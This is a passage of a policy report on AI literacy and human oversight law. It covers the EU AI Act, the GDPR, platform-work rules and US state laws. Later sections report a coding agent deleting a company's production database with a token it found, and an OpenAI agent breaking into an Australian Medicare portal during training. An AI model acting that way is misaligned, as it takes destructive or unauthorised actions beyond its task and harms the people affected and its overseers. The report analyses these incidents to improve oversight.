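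Self-assessment needs to be measured separately, because a course can leave people's confidence unchanged while making it less justified. If the worker believes both before and after the course that they judged 18 of the 20 correctly, but their actual score falls from 15 to 13, they overestimate themselves by three before the course and by five after it.

Existing tests of AI literacy don't measure much of this. A questionnaire can show whether someone knows that AI makes mistakes without showing whether they would notice one. A 2024 systematic review by Lintner, cited by Velasco and colleagues, found that the validated tests were designed for students and the general public, that few had undergone more than basic validity checks, and that none had been tested across cultures.

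Interface's web edition omits the other edition's statement that no published evidence shows that any programme does what Article 4 requires. It makes the milder criticism that validated assessments would let organisations find out whether their training improves understanding. Both editions advise against certificates until such assessments exist. Britain already gives a digital badge to people who complete its government-backed courses. Elements of AI, a free Finnish course that opened in 2018, has had more than two million enrolments, which show demand for the subject but don't measure what people learned.

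#### Does knowing about a risk change what people do?

None of the experiments on supervision tested a literacy course, but two show how people behave after a warning. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment followed discriminatory advice even though the researchers had warned them about it. In the second experiment, participants missed most of the hidden defects in agent-written code, although they knew the supplied checks covered only basic functions.

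In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard about agents' security problems were less careful with approvals. This doesn't show that the knowledge made them careless, but it is still a poor result for any programme that consists mainly of warnings.

Skill in the underlying subject and feedback on missed errors look more promising, because both were associated with better detection of the hidden defects. But participants' confidence had little to do with whether they had found a defect, so people may need separate practice in finding defects and in judging how well they did.

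An employer could test its own course at little cost. It could randomly choose half the staff to take the course first, then give everyone the same set of finished agent runs, some with planted mistakes. Staff would say which runs they accept and how many they think they judged correctly. The employer would compare the two groups on mistakes accepted, sound runs rejected and confidence, and repeat the test some months later. The other half could then take the course, or a better one.

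### Does literacy training blame the user?

The Labor Department tells workers that they "remain responsible for the decisions and outputs they produce with AI tools". This is fair when a worker could have found the mistake, but much less fair when the product hid it. Some approval prompts show a command without showing what it will do to the user's files, and no course can teach people to read information that isn't displayed. Training also can't enable an engineer to check everything their agents write if they produce more in a week than anyone could read.

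Training can even leave workers worse off. After an accident, an employer with a signed attendance sheet can say that the worker knew the risks. This helps make the worker a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. The company that designed the prompt and the manager who set the workload may never have to explain their choices.

One argument for AI literacy is that every safeguard depends on people who know enough to set a spending limit, recognise a warning or decide that a product is unfit for the job. The Commission takes this view in its guidance. According to Data Protection Report, having a human in the loop does not justify an exemption from Article 4, because people need to understand a system before they can genuinely oversee it.

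Some of that knowledge affects how an agent behaves. The coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested stayed within their permitted scope once the request stated the limits. This habit is simple enough to teach in an hour and has better evidence behind it than most of what the frameworks contain. People may not keep it up after the course, though. Yan's participants could write their own rules but mostly chose to be asked each time.

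Literacy programmes can also teach people to examine how AI systems are designed, as well as their own behaviour. In the school framework, pupils study how chatbots hold users' attention with features such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable answers. They also read model cards, which describe a system's intended uses and limits, and propose changes to the system's design. The American framework calls for tailored training for managers, though mainly so that they can support others' use of AI. If a manager also learned to ask whether an agent saves its work as drafts and whether staff can undo its actions, one purchasing decision could prevent more harm than a department-wide course on careful checking.

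## What does the law require of a human overseer?

EU law requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand, override and stop it. It doesn't set how many of the system's mistakes that person must catch. Other laws give people rights against decisions that a machine makes alone, so those rights depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. People could lose these rights when a reviewer clicks "confirm" without reading, and get no benefit from the review.

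### What providers must build in

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and to AI in some products already subject to EU safety law. Its duties fall mainly on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the amended text, which has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design the system, with a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

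Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the safeguards in, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For an agent that screens job applicants, the provider might build in a 48-hour hold on every rejection email, or specify that the deployer have a recruiter reread a sample of rejected applications each week.

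Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Approving each decision in advance is not one of them, so an overseer can satisfy the paragraph whether they are in the loop or on the loop.

Paragraph 5 puts people in the loop only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. According to a recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, this is because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned (artificialintelligenceact.eu). If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five, two working independently will both confirm only one in 25, but the benefit shrinks if the second checker sees the first one's answer.

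The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### What employers must do, and from when

An employer that uses a high-risk system counts as its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This duty is stricter than the general AI literacy duty in Article 4. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and deployers must tell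 job applicants when one helps make decisions about them.

The word "authority" matters because a recruiter may know that a rejection is wrong and still be unable to change it. "Support" presumably includes time. The Act gives no figure for either and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document how their oversight works in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who holds the job but not whether they have the training or time to do it.

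Most employers don't have to comply yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the July amendment moved the start date for the listed uses, including employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to Orrick, a system in a listed use that is on the EU market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an older screening system for years without an overseer who meets Article 26's requirements. Suppliers of AI agents often change the underlying models, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as substantial.

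### Could a recruiter meet the five demands?

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 applications for a job. It scores each one out of 100, emails rejections to the 900 lowest-scoring applicants and passes the other 100 applications to a recruiter, who is the designated overseer. Reading each of the 1,000 applications for three minutes would take the recruiter 50 hours, which would defeat the purpose of having the agent. The letters below refer to the points of Article 14(4).

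**(a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies.** The recruiter can learn the system's general limits from good documentation. Monitoring is harder, because the wrongly rejected applicants are among the 900 whom the recruiter never sees. If 45 of those deserved an interview, reading the shortlist would reveal none of them. Reviewing a random sample of 60 rejected applications would take three hours, and the sample would include at least one of the 45 more than 95% of the time.

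Some faults can't be seen in any single job application. If 500 men and 500 women applied and the AI agent shortlisted 60 men and 40 women, the recruiter would see the gap only by counting. The gap wouldn't prove discrimination, but the recruiter would know where to look. In practice, an overseer can meet the legal requirement to watch for such faults by checking samples and totals, provided that the system supplies them.

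**(b) Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on machines, but the wording doesn't require them to resist it. The requirement is easy to meet formally, since a short course can make anyone aware of the bias, but it may achieve little, because a warning didn't stop the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment from following discriminatory advice.

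**(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 62 could be a predicted chance of success, a rank or a measure of how closely an application matches the advertisement, and the provider can explain which. An agent may also choose its own criteria, such as marking down gaps in employment. The recruiter needs to see those too, and asking the agent for its reasons is not a reliable substitute for seeing them.

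**(d) Disregard, override or reverse the output.** A button that moves an applicant back onto the shortlist is simple to build, but whether anyone uses it depends on the employer. A recruiter whose manager counts hires per week has little reason to reopen rejections. Reversal also does little for the applicant once somebody else has the job.

**(e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.** This is the easiest demand to meet. For a screening agent, a safe state would mean that it sends no more emails and holds the remaining applications for a person to review. But if the recruiter stops the agent after it has sent 300 rejections, the employer still has to tell those applicants that it will look at them again.

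A competent recruiter could therefore meet most of the requirements on the list, given a few hours and a well-designed product, but few could do so by watching the agent work or approving its decisions one at a time. The list also doesn't require any particular result, so a recruiter could have all five abilities and still miss all 45 of the wrongly rejected applicants.

### A right against decisions by machine alone

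Until December 2027, applicants in the EU must rely mainly on older laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A recital gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

The right has exceptions. A company can fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Laws that allow such decisions must also contain suitable safeguards.

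In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaking these rules. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some drivers whose ratings were persistently low. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* by the EDPB, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities. The EDPB adds that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed.

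France's data protection authority, CNIL, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes the decision and says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The appeal may therefore depend on what actually happened between 2018 and 2022.

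#### Where the decision happens

The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the scope of Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score worked.

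The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells applicant scores to employers, depending on how much recruiters rely on the scores. The Court set no percentage threshold. A loan officer who signs every refusal unread clearly draws strongly on the score. Recruiters arguably don't if they often depart from the scores, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did.

### How a token reviewer changes the answer

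The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person to the process without giving that person any decisions to make. If the screening agent sends 900 rejections by itself, Article 22 applies. But if the recruiter must first press "confirm all", then on a literal reading the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicants lose their right to demand human intervention and to contest the result, even though nothing else has changed for them.

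European data protection authorities said in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that a company can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". The review has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer has to consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

This standard is hard to apply from outside, as an earlier dispute about Uber shows. Several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it removed them for alleged fraud. In 2021, the district court accepted Uber's account that a specialist team had made the decisions. In 2023, the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. The courts disagreed about how much evidence of human involvement a company must produce.

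As with approval prompts, a high rate of agreement with the system won't settle such a dispute. The time spent on each case is better evidence. Someone who confirms 900 rejections in 15 minutes has spent an average of one second on each. It also helps to know whether reviewers saw the full file and whether they catch planted mistakes. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides, and to give reviewers enough information to challenge the output.

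#### The British test

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

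The same Act makes it easier to automate decisions fully. The previous law banned significant decisions made solely by automated means unless an exception applied. Organisations can now generally make such decisions, though stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. When they do, they must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

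This gives British employers a clearer choice. They can let the agent reject applicants and give those applicants a way to appeal, or they can have recruiters actually decide. If a recruiter only clicks to approve the agent's decision, the employer gains nothing, because the safeguards still apply. But enforcement depends on regulators and courts detecting this, and an applicant who receives a rejection with a recruiter's name on it may have no reason to suspect that the agent made the decision.

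### Couriers, drivers and other platform workers

The EU's rules for platform work, such as food delivery through an app, go further than the GDPR. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) includes a chapter on "algorithmic management", the use of software to assign, monitor and judge work. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms.

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or make a similarly harmful decision. The directive allows no exception for consent or for a contract. When a platform's software makes or supports a decision, workers can ask for an explanation. For the most serious decisions, the platform must give them written reasons, and they can request a review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks.

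The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and to evaluate the effects of the systems' decisions with workers' representatives at least every two years. As under the AI Act, the overseers need competence, training and authority. The directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this job, including for overriding the system. Article 26 of the AI Act contains no such protection, though a recruiter who oversees a hiring system while trying to meet a target could benefit from it.

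*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported and come from another legal system, but they suggest that many deactivations are overturned when reviewed. A later review can restore an account but doesn't by itself replace the wages lost while it was deactivated, which is a good reason to have a person review the case before deactivation.

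Requiring a person to decide first delays action when the suspicion is correct. A driver who is defrauding passengers can continue until somebody reads the case, so platforms will need reviewers who can act on urgent reports within minutes. If those reviewers have only a few seconds for each case, the directive will have created the same token role ruled out in the GDPR guidelines.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. The main provisions of the Czech draft law should take effect on 1 January 2027,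 according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026).

Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had published no draft by 1 December, including Germany and Denmark. The German debate has increasingly narrowed to who counts as an employee, according to the commentary *A window of opportunity at risk*. The rules on algorithms may therefore get less attention. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, Stawiska (2026) reports that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

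The delay affects workers because they generally can't rely on an EU directive against a private company until it becomes part of national law. A courier in Berlin whose account is closed tomorrow can still rely on the GDPR, but subject to its exceptions and the dispute over what "solely" means.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal counterpart to these rules, so protection depends on the state. California's privacy agency adopted regulations on automated decision-making that took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, pay, lending and housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules for those decisions. They must then tell people before using it, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and in many cases let them opt out. An employer doesn't have to offer the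 opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified person with the power to overturn the decision. Some hiring and work-allocation tools are also exempt from the opt-out requirement if they work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

The Californian regulations apply when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. To keep a tool outside the regulations, a human reviewer must know how to interpret its output, analyse that output together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who presses "confirm all" fails the second requirement. If the recruiter reads each file properly, the rules no longer cover the tool, and applicants lose the right to opt out even if its score still influences every decision.

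Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the first comprehensive state law of its kind, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to start. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the 2024 Act will never take effect. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

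The replacement law requires less of companies in other respects. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objects that many of the industries likely to use AI for such decisions are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. According to the law firm Proskauer, employers that are not exempt must still work out which of their tools for hiring, promotion, pay and performance management the law covers.

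An organization gains less from adding a token reviewer under Colorado's test, because a tool can materially influence a decision even when a person makes it. The table compares how a reviewer affects the way each law applies.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Effect of a reviewer who really decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Based solely on automated processing, including some scores | Usually takes the decision outside the rule |
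| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Takes the decision outside the rule |
| California | Significant decisions where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Takes the decision outside the rule |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Consequential decisions that a tool materially influences | None, if the tool still has a material influence |
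| EU platform directive | Decisions that automated systems take or support | None; suspensions and dismissals require one |

A law that stops applying when a person takes part in the decision rests on the assumption that this person protects those affected at least as well as the rights they lose would have. The experiments on hiring and bail give little support for that assumption. Colorado's law and the platform directive don't depend on it, because people keep their rights whether or not somebody reviewed the decision.

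### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

The law and technology scholar Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they restrict fully automated decisions, require that officials keep discretion to overrule an algorithm, or require that human involvement be meaningful. Research on how people use algorithms suggests that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

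Green also claims that these ineffective rules do harm by legitimising flawed systems. A government that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer critics by promising that an official will check its output. The promise makes the algorithm look safe, so the government adopts a system it might otherwise have had to reject. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

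Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it through a democratic process. Green calls this a move from human to institutional oversight.

The argument depends on what would happen without the rules. If a government or employer would otherwise have rejected a bad system, the promise of a human check does harm by getting it adopted. If it would have used the system anyway, the rule at least gives the people affected grounds to complain. Uber automated its deactivations of drivers while Article 22 was in force, and the drivers' complaints led to a fine. Green could answer that the cheapest way to avoid the next fine is to hire people to approve the system's decisions without reviewing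 them.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that Article 14 doesn't rely on the overseer alone. Providers of high-risk systems have separate duties on risk management, data quality and accuracy, and paragraph 2 treats oversight largely as a defence against the risks that remain after these measures. This is a good answer to the charge that the law permits any system as long as a person oversees it. It is a weaker answer to Green's point about blame, because an employer can still blame a trained and authorised overseer after an accident.

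Others accept Green's evidence and try to improve the overseer's position. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes that effective overseers need enough power over the system, suitable knowledge of it, self-control and the right intentions. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, draws on that work to define oversight as actively monitoring the system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that neither law deals adequately with the quality of oversight or the overseer's place in the wider organisation. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2024) addresses the organisational problem by borrowing principles from democratic institutions, such as collective decisions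 and limited terms of office, so that nobody has to trust a single overseer.

Testing oversight before relying on it is the reply closest to Green's own proposal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the screening agent has a stop button and that the recruiter attended a course. In an experiment, testers would plant wrongly rejected applicants among the 900 and count how many the recruiter found, with and without the sampling tools.

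Experiments cost more than checklists, and their results may not carry over to another employer or a later version of the agent. But the arrangement that Green warns about would pass a checklist. As a reasonable compromise, the provider could run the experiment once for each major version, and employers could repeat a small part of it with their own staff. Article 14 does not specify such a test, but it would be hard to show in any other way that people can oversee a system "effectively".

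## Who should carry the duty of oversight: the user, the employer or the developer?

All three should share the duty, because each controls something the others don't. Developers decide what an agent can do and whether anyone can undo its actions. Employers decide which systems it can reach and how much time staff have to supervise it, while users know what they wanted done. It would be fair to hold each responsible for the failures they were best placed to prevent. After an accident, though, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it, often the user.

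### How the operators took the blame at Three Mile Island

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An earlier article, Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), stresses that the idea covers more than scapegoating. The pattern can arise without anyone planning it, because complex automation tends to draw attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

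One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The automatic systems shut the reactor down and started the backup supply, as designed. But a relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed, so water drained out of the reactor. The backup water couldn't get through either, because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

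The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

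The operators made the accident worse by switching off the pumps, and Elish doesn't claim they did nothing wrong. But the plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. The control room's designers had left out the reading the operators needed most. An operator who makes a real mistake can still be in a moral crumple zone if their share of the blame far exceeds their share of the control. To find out, you have to compare who could have prevented the accident with who gets blamed.

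### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder published an account the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, also published its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

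According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. It needed a token, a key that lets a program give Railway commands, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete production data. A single request wiped the volume in nine seconds.

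The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

Both accounts agree that nobody asked for the deletion. Crane had authorised a task in staging and had created a token for domains, but had not authorised the agent to use that token or to delete anything. The accounts differ on two other points:

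- **The token.** Crane writes that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. They may be talking about different limits. Railway's narrower tokens restrict which projects a token reaches, while Crane wanted tokens that restrict the action as well, such as changing domains and nothing else. A token limited to the production project might still have been able to delete its database.
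- **The backups.** Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps backups off site in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had still not told Crane whether it could recover the data.

#### Who could have prevented it?

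Railway had the simplest remedy. A customer who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind, but when a program sent the same command, Railway deleted the volume immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to programs. The change protects every customer, including those who have never thought about tokens.

PocketOS could have stored the token where the agent couldn't read it and kept a recent backup with another company. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is a fair defence of how it handled the token, but not of its failure to keep a separate recent backup, since the warning about backups was in the documentation.

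Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems, but they didn't stop this one. Anthropic supplied the model that deleted something instead of asking. PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive actions. Crane concludes that such rules only advise a model, and that the service receiving the command has to enforce the limits.

An approval prompt would probably have been a weak safeguard. The request identified the volume by a string of characters beginning "3d2c42fb", and a reader couldn't tell from that string whether the volume held test data or a company's bookings.

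When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced what Crane calls a confession, in which it wrote, in part, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is dramatic but poor evidence, for the reason Passi and Singh give about agents' explanations of their own behaviour. It also directs attention to the agent, the one party that can't pay compensation or change a product.

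#### Where the blame went

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to "a decision to give an artificial intelligence agent access to production code". In Crane's account, nobody made that decision; the agent had a task in staging and found its own way into production. The foundation's wording presents what PocketOS overlooked as a deliberate choice, which is how a moral crumple zone starts to form.

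The companies' accounts are no more neutral. Crane blames Cursor and Railway for nearly everything. The title of Railway's post refers to "your AI", which places the danger with the customer, although Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reads the post as admitting some fault. As a founder, Crane could publish a long rebuttal and reach Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A junior developer who had started the same session would have had much less chance of shifting the blame.

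### The Medicare portal: an agent with no workplace user

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No customer was using the agent. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

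*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes the incident using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then got into the Medicare statistics portal, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports that it retrieved both kinds of file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted data.

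| Date in 2026 (Australia) | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody: the agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, after a review of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
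| 15 September | The same staff confirm that the weakness is real |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | The public, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July. This is probably a mistake for 18 June. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

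OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in Australia, and officials then took about nine more to tell the prime minister's office. OpenAI spent most of the 83 days unaware of the breach, but it also waited about four weeks after recording it to send the email. The company was late to discover other incidents too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October it disclosed two more incidents that it rated critical, again months after they had happened.

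People could argue about how much the customer should have known in the PocketOS case, but in the Services Australia case the developer, OpenAI, had set the task, run the agent and left off the safeguards. Services Australia could have secured its portal better, but it had no agreement with OpenAI, no record of what the agent was doing and no way to stop it.

### What each answer expects of people's attention

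The question of who should oversee an agent has four common answers. Each relies on human attention in a different way, and the two incidents test them differently.

| Answer | What people have to do | At PocketOS | At the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves actions | Read every request as carefully as the first | Recognise a volume from its code | There was no user |
| The employer provides time, authority and audits | Review the work in hours set aside for it | Find the exposed token beforehand | OpenAI was both developer and employer |
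| The developer designs for safety and discloses failures | Notice a few clear signals, or nothing at all | Undo the deletion within 48 hours | Confine the agent and report sooner |
| Software checks actions under human rules | Decide in advance what to forbid, then test the check | Block the request within nine seconds | Block the attempt to get in |

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before doing anything consequential. Passi and Singh quote this as a typical promise. The promise holds only if users stay attentive and each approval request shows what will happen. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that neither condition can be relied on when there are many requests. Approval makes more sense for actions that are rare, important and easy to understand.

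In their recommendations of July 2026, Passi and Singh treat attention to an agent's work as an expense the employer must bear. An organisation that makes someone responsible for an agent should give them time, training and staff, and count the supervision as part of their job. It should also decide in advance who can halt the agent, withdraw its passwords, order it to redo the work or challenge a result before anyone relies on it.

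The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, similarly advises organisations using agents for cyber defence to set explicit limits on what the agents may plan and do alone, keep logs, and be able to interrupt the agents. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* adds that a person should approve high-impact or sensitive actions.

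Employers can pay for more hours of review, but reviewers' vigilance is limited. In two hours a week, an engineer could read only a small fraction of the agent output that Anthropic's engineers receive. That time is better spent reviewing samples, running tests and checking what the agent can access. An hour spent looking for forgotten access tokens would have helped PocketOS more than a month of approval prompts.

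Passi and Singh also want employers to require their suppliers to agree to audits. A company would adopt an agent only if the contract gave it the relevant logs, a right to independent assessment, and rules on how long the supplier keeps data and which incidents it must disclose. Those incidents would include cases where the agent reached a plausible answer by a bad method, as well as security breaches.

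A hospital group or a government department could probably negotiate such terms, but a business the size of PocketOS mostly has to accept the supplier's standard ones. A contract also protects only the organisations that sign it, so it would not have protected Services Australia.

Passi and Singh ask developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, to explain what each setting does, and to choose what to display to suit the task and the person. An expert doing high-stakes work may need the detailed record, while a novice may need alerts and a short summary. This approach relies on people noticing problems when they get the right information at the right time, which is more realistic than expecting them to read everything. The mixed results of Magentic-UI's redesigned displays suggest that such displays are still hard to design well.

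Some design choices barely depend on human attention. If a deletion becomes permanent only after 48 hours, the data can be recovered even if nobody was watching when it was deleted, as long as someone notices the loss within that time. An access token that can only change domains cannot delete data, whether or not anyone is watching.

Disclosure is the weaker part of the developer's duty. Passi and Singh include it in what employers should demand, but not in their recommendations to developers. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. The framework is voluntary, so outsiders have no right to receive a report or enforce a deadline. People with no connection to the developer would gain these rights only through a legal duty to notify them.

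One answer is for people to set the rules and for automated checks to enforce them. People then make their decisions before the work starts, when they are fresh and have time to think. This assumes that they can foresee what matters, which neither PocketOS nor Railway did. They also have to keep testing whether the software enforces the rules. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

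### A division of duties

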